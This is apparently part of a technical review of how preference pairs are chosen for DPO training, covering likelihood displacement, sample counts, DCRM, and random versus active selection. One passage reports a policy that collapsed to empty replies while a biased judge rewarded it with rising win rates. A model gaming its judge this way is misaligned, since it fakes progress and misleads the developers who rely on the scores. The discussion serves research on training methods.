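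Suppose the chosen response's gradient has length 1 and the rejected one's has length 1.2. If the two answers are quite different, and the cosine of the angle between their gradients is 0.3, the chosen response's log-probability rises by 0.64 units and the rejected one's falls by 1.08. If the cosine is 0.9, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 0.08 and the rejected one's by 0.36. The loss improves in both cases. When two answers about stale bread share most of their sentences, lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the sentences it shares with the chosen one.

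Probabilities must add up to one, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely, and the pair's label does not determine which. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both responses in a pair were often refusals, and the probability they lost went partly to harmful answers. They traced the effect to pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations, and filtering out the most similar pairs largely prevented it.

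Later rounds of self-judged training produce many pairs of this kind, because one model writes both responses and they grow more alike each round. Displacement does less harm if the probability moves to answers at least as good as the chosen one, but the loss doesn't ensure that. Using rejected responses from the initial model should reduce the risk, because they differ more from the chosen ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues tracked scores and similarity but not the probability of the chosen response, so their experiments don't test this. Checking it would take almost no extra compute, because DPO already computes the log-probability of both responses at every step. A developer only has to record whether the log-probability of the chosen response is falling.

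## Best versus worst with hundreds of samples per prompt

When a policy's answers become more alike, drawing more of them is an obvious remedy. In the simple normal model of judge error, going from 5 samples per prompt to 200 widens the expected score gap between best and worst from 2.3 to 5.5 standard deviations. For a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the share of mislabeled pairs falls from about 17% to about 1%. In this model, more samples can only help, and the only drawback is the extra compute.

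Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this pairing and found that adding samples stopped helping early on. They used two versions each of Llama 3 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One version was the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the other was a base model that Xiao's team had lightly fine-tuned. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 instructions, and a trained reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers. The team then trained each model with DPO for one pass over the data, using one pair per prompt. The experiments varied the number of candidate responses, but because they included only one round of preference training, they didn't test what happens as responses converge.

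The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under the best-versus-worst rule. The last column is the calculated average distance from the prompt's mean score down to the lowest of n normally distributed scores.

| Samples per prompt | Win rate | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 23.75% | |
| 2 | 31.86% | −0.56 SD |
| 5 | 45.23% | −1.16 SD |
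| 20 | 46.88% | −1.87 SD |
| 60 | 42.98% | −2.32 SD |
| 200 | 43.11% | −2.75 SD |
| 400 | 42.01% | −2.97 SD |

Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 5 raised the win rate by 13 points. Going from 5 to 20 added less than 2 points, and beyond 20 the win rate fell by 4 or 5. The other models did no better. The instruction-tuned Mistral's win rate rose slightly and then fell, the lightly tuned Mistral's fell, and the lightly tuned Llama's fluctuated without a trend.

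### Seven positions in the reward distribution

To find out which response caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's rewards. (Here $\sigma$ is always a standard deviation, not the sigmoid function from the DPO loss.) They kept seven responses per prompt: the highest-scoring one, the lowest-scoring one, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. These form 21 kinds of pair, with the higher-scoring response always used as the chosen one. They made a separate training set from each kind of pair and trained four models on each set, which produced 84 policies.

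Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18% with the pair at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu-2\sigma$, about 3 points above best versus worst of 5 and 5 points above best versus worst of the same 200 responses. With the closer pair at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu+\sigma$, it reached 34.63%, which is less than half of the wider pair's improvement over the untrained model. None of the 84 policies did worse than the model it started from.

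They repeated 11 of the pairs with 400 samples per prompt:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| $\mu$ | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42% | |

With the highest-scoring response as chosen, the win rate is nearly the same whether the rejected response scores at $\mu-2\sigma$ or at the mean. It drops when the rejected response is too good, which is the near-tie problem again, and also when the rejected response is the very worst sample.

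Each figure comes from one training run, but some further runs with 200 samples give some idea of how much results vary when the training data is similar. In these runs, Xiao and colleagues rejected the responses closest to $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$. If scores are roughly normal, a pool of 200 rarely contains anything that low, so the closest response is usually the minimum and the training sets are nearly the same. The win rates were 44.10% and 43.61%, compared with 43.11% for rejecting the minimum. Rejecting the response at $\mu-2\sigma$ gave 48.12%. A drop of 4 or 5 points is therefore probably real, while differences of a point or less within the plateau may be noise.

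### The worst of a random five

Xiao and colleagues derive a simple rule from these results. The chosen response is the highest-scoring of all n samples, and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of a random five. As n grows, the chosen response improves and the rejected one stays about as bad. They describe the worst of five as an effective stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$ when there are too few samples to estimate the distribution.

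The worst of five samples is not a close stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. The expected minimum of five normal draws is $\mu-1.16\sigma$, and only 11% of such minimums fall below $\mu-2\sigma$. It takes about 27 draws for the expected minimum to reach $\mu-2\sigma$. The paper's appendix approximates the expected extreme of n draws as $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations from the mean, which holds only for very large n. For n = 5 this gives 1.79, which may be why the two seemed to match.

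The rule still works because the plateau is wide. A rejected response at $\mu-1.16\sigma$ lies well inside it, and the worst of five lands above the mean, where near-ties begin, for only one prompt in 32. So the position $\mu-2\sigma$ matters less than Xiao and colleagues claim, at least when the chosen response is the best of hundreds, and a developer mainly needs to avoid the two ends of the range when picking the rejected response.

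With this rule, win rates rose fairly steadily from 5 samples to 200 on all four models, apart from a slight fall for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The rule also produced gains with a second reward model, Skywork, though they eventually leveled off. On tests with checkable answers, the extra samples made almost no difference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 75.1% of grade-school math problems before training, 76.9% after training with 5 samples and 77.3% with 200. On science questions, it scored 61.4% with both 5 and 200 samples.

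The advantage over a well-run baseline is also small. In their comparison with earlier work, Xiao and colleagues report a win rate of 49.1% for their method at 400 samples. (This is apparently not the worst-of-five version, since the figure matches the one for the highest score against $\mu-2\sigma$.) The earlier study whose setup they followed reported 48.2% for best versus worst of only 5, but when Xiao and colleagues ran that baseline themselves, it reached 45.2%. Their method gains 3 or 4 points over their own run of the baseline, while the two groups' runs of it differ by 3 points. To get that gain, a developer would have to generate 24 million responses instead of 300,000.

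Stopping early on prompts where more samples are unlikely to help avoids some of this computation. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first draws three responses, fits a normal distribution to their rewards, and continues only while the expected improvement in the best reward exceeds a set threshold per sample. Over seven rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on mathematics problems was close to that of a fixed 16 samples, and the average number of samples per prompt fell from round to round as the model grew more consistent.

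That fits the shrinking gap in self-judged training, and it limits how much a large pool can help. Once a prompt's responses are nearly alike, its $\sigma$ is small, and even a pair four standard deviations apart may differ little in quality. The positions that worked in one round on a fresh model may not be the right ones in a fourth round.

### Why rejecting the very worst does harm

Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. They recorded the training loss for six kinds of pair, all with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. The loss barely fell when the rejected response was at $\mu+2\sigma$, presumably because the policy could not distinguish the two responses. It fell further as the rejected response got worse, and was lowest for best versus worst, but the policy trained on those pairs performed worse than the ones trained on pairs from the plateau. In a separate comparison,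 the loss under best versus worst also fell as the pool grew from 5 to 400 responses, but the win rate did not improve.

This is unlikely to be overfitting in the sense of memorizing the training data. DPO made a single pass, so the loss at each step came from pairs on which the policy had not yet trained. A low loss means that the policy had learned to tell the chosen response from the rejected one in new pairs of the same kind, but this didn't make its answers much better. Perhaps the lowest-scoring response of 200 has an obvious flaw, such as being in the wrong language. The policy would soon learn to avoid that flaw, the weights on the remaining pairs would fall, and it would learn little about the difference between an adequate answer and a good one.

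Their theoretical argument is weaker. They put the reward model's scores into $\log \text{sigmoid}(\text{reward gap})$, which flattens out as the gap grows, and conclude that the learning signal fades. But the DPO loss uses the policy's implied rewards, not the reward model's scores. The reward model's gaps are also far too small to reach the flat part of the curve. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measured average gaps of 0.03 to 0.04 on ArmoRM's scale between the best and worst of 5 responses. The sigmoid of 0.04 is 0.51, and the sigmoid of a gap three times as large is 0.53.

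The results with 400 samples also count against any explanation based on gap size alone. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest score is about $3\sigma$ above the mean and the lowest about $3\sigma$ below. Pairing the highest-scoring response with one at $\mu-2\sigma$ then gives the same gap, roughly $5\sigma$, as pairing one at $\mu+2\sigma$ with the lowest-scoring response. The first pairing reached 49.09% and the second 39.35%. Unless the distribution has a much longer tail below the mean than above it, the problem is the lowest-scoring response itself.

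The worst of several hundred responses may be broken. Language models sampled at random occasionally repeat themselves endlessly, stop mid-sentence or answer a different question. Suppose 1% of responses are like this. The worst of 5 will be broken for 5% of prompts, the worst of 20 for 18%, and the worst of 200 for 87%. Training against such text teaches the policy to avoid something it hardly ever does. Wan and colleagues found that reward distributions do sometimes have extreme low outliers, and their method replaces very low scores with the mean so that they don't distort its estimates. In one run, Xiao and colleagues chose the response closest to $\mu-3\sigma$, which would skip any score far below that point, but the run still reached only 44.10%. So if broken responses are to blame, most of them must score only moderately below the ordinary bad ones.

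The remaining possible explanation is judge error, since the lowest score in a large pool is partly the reward model's mistake. In the normal model this does no special harm, because the lowest-scored response is still worse on average than the one above it, and label errors become rarer as n grows. The explanation works only if the judge occasionally makes a huge error, such as giving a sound but unusual answer a terrible score. Such cases are rare among 5 samples, but with 200 the lowest score is much more likely to be one of them. The same should then happen at the top, where the highest score would often belong to a badly overrated response. But with the rejected response at $\mu-2\sigma$, choosing the highest score gave 48.12% and choosing $\mu+2\sigma$ gave 48.18%. The reward model's large errors would therefore have to consist mostly of underrating responses.

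Xiao and colleagues' data don't show whether the rejected responses were broken text or good text with a terrible score, since both would be rare, low-scoring and easy for the policy to distinguish from other responses. Reading a hundred or so of the rejected responses would probably settle it, as would rerunning best versus worst after filtering out the broken ones.

### A large reward gap between similar responses

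Huang and Goyal approach the same problem through the text of the two responses. Two answers may differ in correctness, which the policy should learn, and also in length, tone and layout, which it will learn whether anyone wants it to or not. Their distance-calibrated reward margin, DCRM, is high when the reward gap is large relative to everything else that differs:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\text{sigmoid}(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

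Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap, and $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. For gaps as small as ArmoRM's, the numerator is almost exactly a quarter of the gap, so DCRM in effect measures reward gap per unit of distance. For example, a pair with a gap of 0.04 and a total distance of 550 scores lower than a pair with a gap of 0.03 and a total distance of 300.

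To use it, a developer computes DCRM for every pair in the pool and keeps the pair with the highest value. The next table compares this method with best-versus-worst pairing on the same pools of 5 responses per prompt, again with UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, with the Arena-Hard score in parentheses. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for both benchmarks.

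| Policy and source of responses | Best versus worst | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, its own | 22.36% (16.67) | 22.41% (16.07) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B's | 15.49% (10.42) | 17.42% (10.99) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, its own | 22.80% (18.88) | 24.77% (20.25) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Mistral-7B's | 19.43% (16.03) | 21.73% (16.62) |

Where there are gains, they are about 2 points, which is not much more than the standard error of a single win rate near 23%. They are consistent, though, as the two models' MT-Bench scores and raw win rates also rose in all four comparisons. Huang and Goyal suspect that Llama 2's own responses are so alike that best versus worst already finds pairs with little extra difference. For Llama-3.2-1B, the DCRM rule reduced the average reward gap by 15%, but it also reduced the edit distance by 18% and the log-probability difference by nearly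 half.

They also removed each term in turn, using Llama 2's own responses. Without the reward gap, the rule picks the two most similar responses, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 22.41% to 14.81%. Removing the log-probability term hardly changed the win rate. Removing the edit distance raised it to 24.04% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 16.07 to 14.61, so whether that term helps depends on the benchmark. Edit distance isn't divided by length, so a pair of short answers gets a higher DCRM than a pair of long ones with the same proportion of changed words. Some of the effect may therefore come from a preference for short responses.

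Across a range of training sets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in length-controlled win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. This support is weaker than it looks because pairs of the policy's own responses tend to have the highest DCRM, so the correlation partly reflects the advantage of on-policy data. Huang and Goyal also checked the mechanism directly. They had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs, then counted how many were improvements in something relevant, such as accuracy. The DCRM rule raised this share from 43.3% to 44.8% for Llama-3.2-1B's own responses and lowered it from 41.8% to 41.5% for Llama 2's. With 600 differences per set, neither change is distinguishable from chance.

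DCRM is designed to favor similar pairs, the kind that Razin, Malladi and colleagues removed to prevent likelihood displacement. Requiring a large reward gap rules out near-duplicates, which may be enough to prevent displacement, but Huang and Goyal do not report what happened to the probability of the chosen responses. They also used at most 5 samples per prompt. In a pool of 200, the lowest-scoring response probably differs from the best in many irrelevant ways, so DCRM might avoid choosing it without needing a fixed position like $\mu-2\sigma$.

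### Replacing the worst response with a random one

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *RS-DPO*. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and scored them with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. Pairing the best response with the worst outperformed pairing it with a random one on both of their prompt sets. On MT-Bench, training on best-versus-random pairs left the policy worse than the model it started from. They attributed this to prompts where the random response happened to be good.

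This is compatible with the plateau that Xiao and colleagues found. The worst of 16 lies around $\mu-1.77\sigma$ on average, inside the safe range. A random response scores $\mu$ on average, but roughly one in five falls within a standard deviation of the best, close enough to make the pair a near-tie. Khaki and colleagues got their best results by keeping every pair whose reward gap exceeded a threshold. That rule can keep up to 120 pairs per prompt, so it gave them more training data than best versus worst, as well as a different selection of pairs.

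A later experiment drew both responses in the pair at random. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) ran DPO as a baseline for a new training loss. They sampled 6 responses per prompt and had ArmoRM label either the best and worst or two drawn at random. They report that DPO did better on random pairs in multiple cases. They measured this with ArmoRM's scores for the trained policy's answers to new prompts, corrected for length. The table shows the corrected scores for policies trained directly from the starting model.

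| Model and prompts | Before training | Best versus worst | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 0.1518 | 0.1706 | 0.1716 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 0.1598 | 0.1777 | 0.1795 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.1294 | 0.1493 | 0.1489 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.1348 | 0.1484 | 0.1449 |

Random pairs scored slightly higher on Magpie-Air, a set of synthetic instructions, and best versus worst scored higher on UltraFeedback. Only the last row shows a sizable difference, about a quarter of the total improvement. Without the length correction, best versus worst also led for Mistral on Magpie-Air, 0.1820 to 0.1810. Some of its advantage there evidently came from longer answers, as expected, since the rule exaggerates the judge's biases.

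The design of this test favors random pairs. Their main disadvantage is that the judge mislabels more of them, but here ArmoRM both labeled the pairs and graded the results, so no label was wrong by ArmoRM's own scores. Random pairs would probably do somewhat worse on an independent measure of quality, because the wrong labels would then count.

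## Random pairs against actively selected pairs

Best-versus-worst pairing requires the judge to score every response in the candidate pool, while random pairing and active selection require only one judgment per pair. Active selection also has to choose the pairs first, usually with an estimate based on the policy's own probabilities. The method comes from work with human annotators, whose labels are expensive. An AI judge's labels are cheap, so active selection is worthwhile only if it produces a better policy from the same number of pairs.

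### Two fresh responses at a time

In early 2024, most preference datasets were assembled before training began, so they became more off-policy with every update. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed dataset with a loop called online AI feedback (OAIF). At each step, the current policy samples two responses to a prompt, a prompted language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair immediately. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss, which is the ordinary DPO loss applied to fresh pairs.

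In human evaluations on several tasks, OAIF did better than both the same kind of training on fixed pairs and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Guo and colleagues could also steer the feedback by rewording the annotator's instructions. The comparison with fixed pairs shows the value of fresh responses, but it doesn't show that random pairing is a good rule, because two responses per prompt form only one possible pair.

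*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticized OAIF for reducing the annotator's opinion to a binary label and proposed training on numerical rewards instead. A binary label doesn't record how much better the judge considered the preferred response. This matters more for random pairs than for best-versus-worst pairs, because more of the random pairs are near-ties.

### Active selection against a random baseline

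*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an active rule, in a loop like OAIF's. They trained four policies (Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B), after fine-tuning each one on good responses. They used three sets of 10,000 examples: one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, and one from UltraFeedback. Each run took 625 steps with 64 pairs per step, and they ran every setting with three random seeds.

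The judges ranged widely in quality. The weakest was a small reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model. Beaver-7B is a reward model for safety, and Skywork-Reward-V2 is a strong general one. The rest were three sizes of GPT-5 (nano, mini and standard), which Oh and colleagues prompted to compare responses with minimal reasoning. The judge that labeled a policy's training pairs also compared the trained policy with the policy before training, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement by that judge's standards.

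The active rule has two steps:

1. Rank the prompts by entropy, which Oh and colleagues estimate as the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the policy's sampled responses, and keep the highest. Entropy is high when the policy could answer in many ways. The estimate isn't divided by length, so prompts with long answers also rank high.
2. Among those prompts, label the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin $|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|$, where $\hat r$ is the reward that the policy's own probabilities imply.

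Oh and colleagues describe the second step with two responses per prompt. In that form, the rule selects which prompts to label rather than which of several responses to the same prompt to compare.

The paper reports that active selection did not consistently improve win rate. With the GPT-5 judges, it did worse than random pairing in all six settings. The table gives means and standard deviations over seeds.

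| Prompts and judge | Policy | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 ± 2.9% | 78.5 ± 5.2% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2% | 66.4 ± 1.0% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 ± 2.2% | 65.1 ± 3.1% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 ± 1.3% | 49.1 ± 1.5% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 ± 2.7% | 51.6 ± 1.4% |
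| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1% | 49.0 ± 0.9% |

In the last three rows, active selection left the policy roughly where it started. Random pairs had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, judge and policy, and active selection had the higher average in the other 10.

Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses from a capable model are already varied enough for random pairs to train it well. Selecting pairs with large margins may also be part of the problem. A large margin means training has already given the policy a strong preference between the two responses. If the judge agrees with that preference, the DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$ is small and the pair has little effect. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so the second step of the rule cannot distinguish between pairs.

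Active selection also took about 20 times as long. One full cycle of sampling, selecting and training took 181 seconds on an H200 chip, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. This difference would matter less if a person took several minutes to label each pair.

### Did active selection prevent collapse?

Besides win rates, Oh and colleagues measured how training changed the policy's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. For Gemma-2B on the harmlessness prompts with the Beaver judge, accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points with random pairs and by +0.06 ± 0.36 with active selection. With the DeBERTa judge, the changes were −12.35 ± 14.08 and −0.39 ± 0.84. They conclude that active selection may stabilize fragile models even though it doesn't raise win rates.

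The evidence for this is weak. A mean of −9.55 with a standard deviation of 15.90 would result if one of the three runs lost about 28 points and the other two hardly changed. If every run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing, there would still be a 30% chance that none of three runs collapsed.

The UltraFeedback results don't show the same protection. With the Skywork judge, active selection and random pairs both lost more than 9 points on average for Gemma-2B and for Qwen3-1.7B. With the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 ± 18.90 points under active selection and gained 1.11 under random pairing. If a standard deviation above 10 points indicates a collapsed run, random pairing had collapsed runs in six of the 27 settings and active selection in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

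A biased judge can reward a policy even as its responses collapse. During one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 responses in a sample were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to over 70%. An empty reply to a harmful request is harmless, and the judge apparently rewarded that. A Llama policy trained with the DeBERTa judge answered a question about naphthalene with a claim about an election. Repeated training on fresh pairs makes this worse because the policy can keep moving toward whatever the judge overrates, and selecting different pairs doesn't change what the judge rewards.

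All of these policies have at most 7 billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule. They didn't test pairing the responses the judge scored highest and lowest, which did about as well as random pairing in a small comparison by Matrenok and colleagues.

### Designing a first batch

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* appears to contradict this. Han and colleagues studied how to allocate a fixed number of labels across a pool of responses when no labels exist yet, and found that selecting pairs by design works better than selecting them arbitrarily.

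Their analysis starts from how a label on pair $e$ can inform the policy. Let $g(e)$ be the gradient of the pair's DPO margin with respect to the policy's parameters. For a policy that is linear in features of the response, $g(e)$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features. A pairing rule $D$ then has an information matrix:

$$\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}\big[g(e)\,g(e)^\top\big]$$

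The matrix records how sensitive the chosen pairs are, on average, to a parameter change in each direction. If both responses mention the freezer or neither does in every pair about stale bread, the entry for that feature is zero, and no number of labels on those pairs will show whether people want it mentioned.

Another matrix, $I$, the policy's Fisher information, records how much the policy's output probabilities change when the parameters move in each direction. With $n$ labels, the trained policy falls short of the best possible one by an amount proportional to

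$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big)$$

Han and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound for DPO and, with a different constant, a lower bound for any method that learns from the same labels. They use a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions that no comparison could reveal. Their design rule chooses $D$ to minimize the trace. It gives more labels to directions that strongly affect the policy's output and that the other pairs reveal poorly.

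Suppose half of the available pairs differ only in whether they mention the freezer and half differ only in tone. Suppose also that the feature differences are equal in size and that the policy's output is nine times as sensitive to the first feature, as measured by $I$. If a share $q$ of the labels goes to the freezer pairs, the trace is proportional to $9/q + 1/(1-q)$. An even split gives 20. The best split, with three quarters of the labels on the freezer pairs, gives 16. The designed batch therefore needs 20% fewer labels for the same result.

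The ideal design depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before training. Han and colleagues use the reference model instead and prove that the resulting design is worse than the ideal one by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far the reference model is from the best policy. In simulations that satisfied the theory's assumptions, this design did almost as well as the ideal one. Drawing both responses in proportion to the reference model's probabilities, as random on-policy pairing does, worked poorly. But the simulations had a fixed list of possible responses, so the same few likely ones kept recurring. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so random pairs from it should be more varied.

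For real models, the features of each response are the hidden state at its last token. The experiments used IMDb film reviews, with GPT-2-large as the policy and a sentiment classifier as the reward. In the first version, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The design selected 175 of these pairs, and the baseline used the first 175. In the second version, the policy wrote 8 responses to each of 175 prompts. The design drew one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt, and the baseline paired the first two responses, which amounts to random pairing. The first version ran 30 times and the second 80 times, with seven values of $\beta$. In both versions, the designed batches gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model.

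The larger test used Pythia-2.8B and the 160,800 pairs in the HH-RLHF training set. GPT-4.1 compared each policy's responses with the dataset's chosen responses. At budgets of 80,400 and 96,480 pairs (50% and 60% of the pool), it preferred the policy's response more often when the policy was trained on the designed selection than when it was trained on the baseline selection, at all three sampling temperatures. But each prompt came with one ready-made pair, so the test concerns which examples to keep from an existing dataset. The baseline took the first pairs in the pool. If the pool was sorted in some way, the baseline may have had a less balanced mix of helpfulness and harmlessness examples, which would explain part of the gain.

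### How both results can be right

Only the IMDb test with 8 responses per prompt tested how to choose a pair from a pool of the policy's own responses, and it used a small model and 175 labels. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so a better design helps most when labels are few. Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps and kept sampling new responses, so random pairs had many more chances to cover the useful directions.

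The selection criteria also differ: Han and colleagues look for pairs whose features differ in useful ways, regardless of the margin, while Oh and colleagues look for pairs on which the policy already has a strong preference. The failure of Oh and colleagues' rule is therefore weak evidence about a design based on features, which nobody has yet compared with random pairs over repeated rounds with an AI judge.

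### How much one label can teach

The usual case for close pairs comes from the Bradley-Terry model. If one response beats the other with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward, the information that a single label carries about $\Delta$ is

$$p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 at an exact tie, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Estimating $\Delta$ to a given precision therefore takes 2.8 times as many labels at $p = 0.9$ as at a tie, and 25 times as many at $p = 0.99$. When one answer is obviously better, the label is predictable and adds little information.

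Han and colleagues' matrix omits this factor. Their proofs replace it with its maximum of one quarter, and the constants in the theorem absorb the difference. The omission does not change the design they compute for a first batch, because they evaluate it at the reference model, where every implied reward is zero and every pair has $p = 0.5$.

The information that a label carries about the policy's parameters is $p(1-p)\,g(e)\,g(e)^\top$. A close pair is therefore valuable only if the two responses also differ in content, because otherwise $g(e)$ is almost zero. The most useful close pairs are those in which one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer, since the label then shows how to weigh accuracy against clarity.

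When two responses differ in only one feature, the most informative pair has a clear favorite rather than a tie. If the feature difference is $d$ and its true weight is $w$, then $\Delta = wd$, and the information about $w$ is $d^2 p(1-p)$. A larger difference raises $d^2$ but lowers $p(1-p)$, and their product peaks at $\Delta \approx 2.4$, where $p$ is about 0.92. The claim that close pairs are most informative holds for pairs that differ equally in content.

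In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 agreed with the reference labels on 66.3% of the pairs with small gaps and 94.1% of those with large gaps. By the formula, these averages mean that a label on a small-gap pair carries four times as much information as one on a large-gap pair. But at the start of DPO training, the average push toward the better response is $2p - 1$ times what a perfect judge would give, which is 0.33 for small gaps and 0.88 for large ones.

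Information determines how precisely a method could estimate the reward difference if it fitted all the labels fully, while the push determines how far one early training step moves the policy toward the better answer. A short DPO run probably gains more from clear-cut pairs. Once the policy has learned these, their weights fall, but it can still learn from the closer pairs.

### When the judge's close calls are biased

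The information argument assumes that the judge's verdicts on close pairs are noisy but unbiased. Suppose the judge gives the longer answer a bonus worth 1 unit of reward. When two answers are equally good, the judge picks the longer one 73% of the time instead of 50%. When the longer answer is worse by 3 units, the judge picks it 12% of the time instead of 5%. The bias therefore makes the judge favor the longer answer more often by 23 percentage points in the close pair and by 7 in the other.

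The slope of $\sigma(\Delta)$ is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $\Delta$ is near 0, so verdicts on close pairs are the most sensitive to small differences in quality and just as sensitive to small biases. If the judge always adds the same bonus for length, the policy learns the judge's preferences faster from close pairs, including that bonus. With enough data, it would learn them from wide pairs too.

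Selecting close pairs does more harm if the judge uses length or formatting only to break ties. Labels on pairs with a wide quality gap then depend on quality alone, so a developer who selects close pairs fills the dataset with labels based on length or formatting. Random tie-breaking does less harm. A judge's preference for whichever answer comes first affects the policy like random error, provided the developer shuffles the order.

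A developer can test for this before training by checking how often the judge picks the longer or more heavily formatted answer in a sample of close pairs. If a trusted annotator picks it much less often on the same pairs, part of the extra information in the judge's labels is about the judge's bias.

### Small and large implicit margins

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested both ends of the implicit-margin range, whereas Oh and colleagues later sampled from only one end. They started from Llama-3-8B, which they had already trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples with fine-tuning and DPO, so the policy had nonzero margins from the start. It wrote 8 responses to each of up to 20,000 new prompts. Of the 28 possible pairs per prompt, they labeled the one with the smallest implicit margin, the one with the largest, or, as a random baseline,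 the first two responses.

Training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave the best policy, followed by random pairs and then the pairs with the largest margins. The order was the same when one random pair was taken per prompt and the pairs were ranked by margin across the whole dataset. In that version, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

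They then ran three rounds with 5,000 labeled pairs each. The policy improved in all three rounds when trained on the pairs with the smallest margins, but with random pairs it improved for one or two rounds and then declined. Labeling more pairs in early rounds than in late ones gave a win rate of 13.5% with GPT-4 as the evaluator, compared with 13.1% for the same number in each round and 12.1% for more pairs in late rounds. With 805 test prompts, those differences are within the margin of error.

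These results agree with those of Oh and colleagues, whose active rule picked large margins and did no better than random. The information argument is a doubtful explanation for the results, although they seem to support it. Yang, Cui and colleagues report that the policy's implied ranking matched the label for 55% of the pairs with the smallest margins within a prompt and 63% of those with the largest. Putting these rates into $p(1-p)$ gives 0.248 and 0.233, a difference of only 6%.

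Overconfidence may explain more. For a pair on which the policy has margin $m$ and the label agrees with it with probability $p$, the average DPO push toward widening the margin is

$$p\,\sigma(-m) - (1-p)\,\sigma(m) = p - \sigma(m)$$

A margin of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the response the policy favors is better. If the labels agree with the policy only 63% of the time, the average push on the margin is 0.63 − 0.88 = −0.25, which moves the policy back toward the reference model. If pairs are selected for the largest margins, many of the labels would then undo earlier training. This could also be why active selection left Qwen2.5-7B so close to its starting point in the UltraFeedback runs, though neither group tested this.

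A small implicit margin shows that the policy has little preference between the two responses. They may still differ in quality, and the judge may easily tell which is better. Yang, Cui and colleagues couldn't study biased judgments of close pairs because they treated PairRM, the reward model that labeled the pairs, as the ground truth. GPT-4's separate evaluation offers some protection against results that score well only with PairRM, but the two models may favor some of the same styles.

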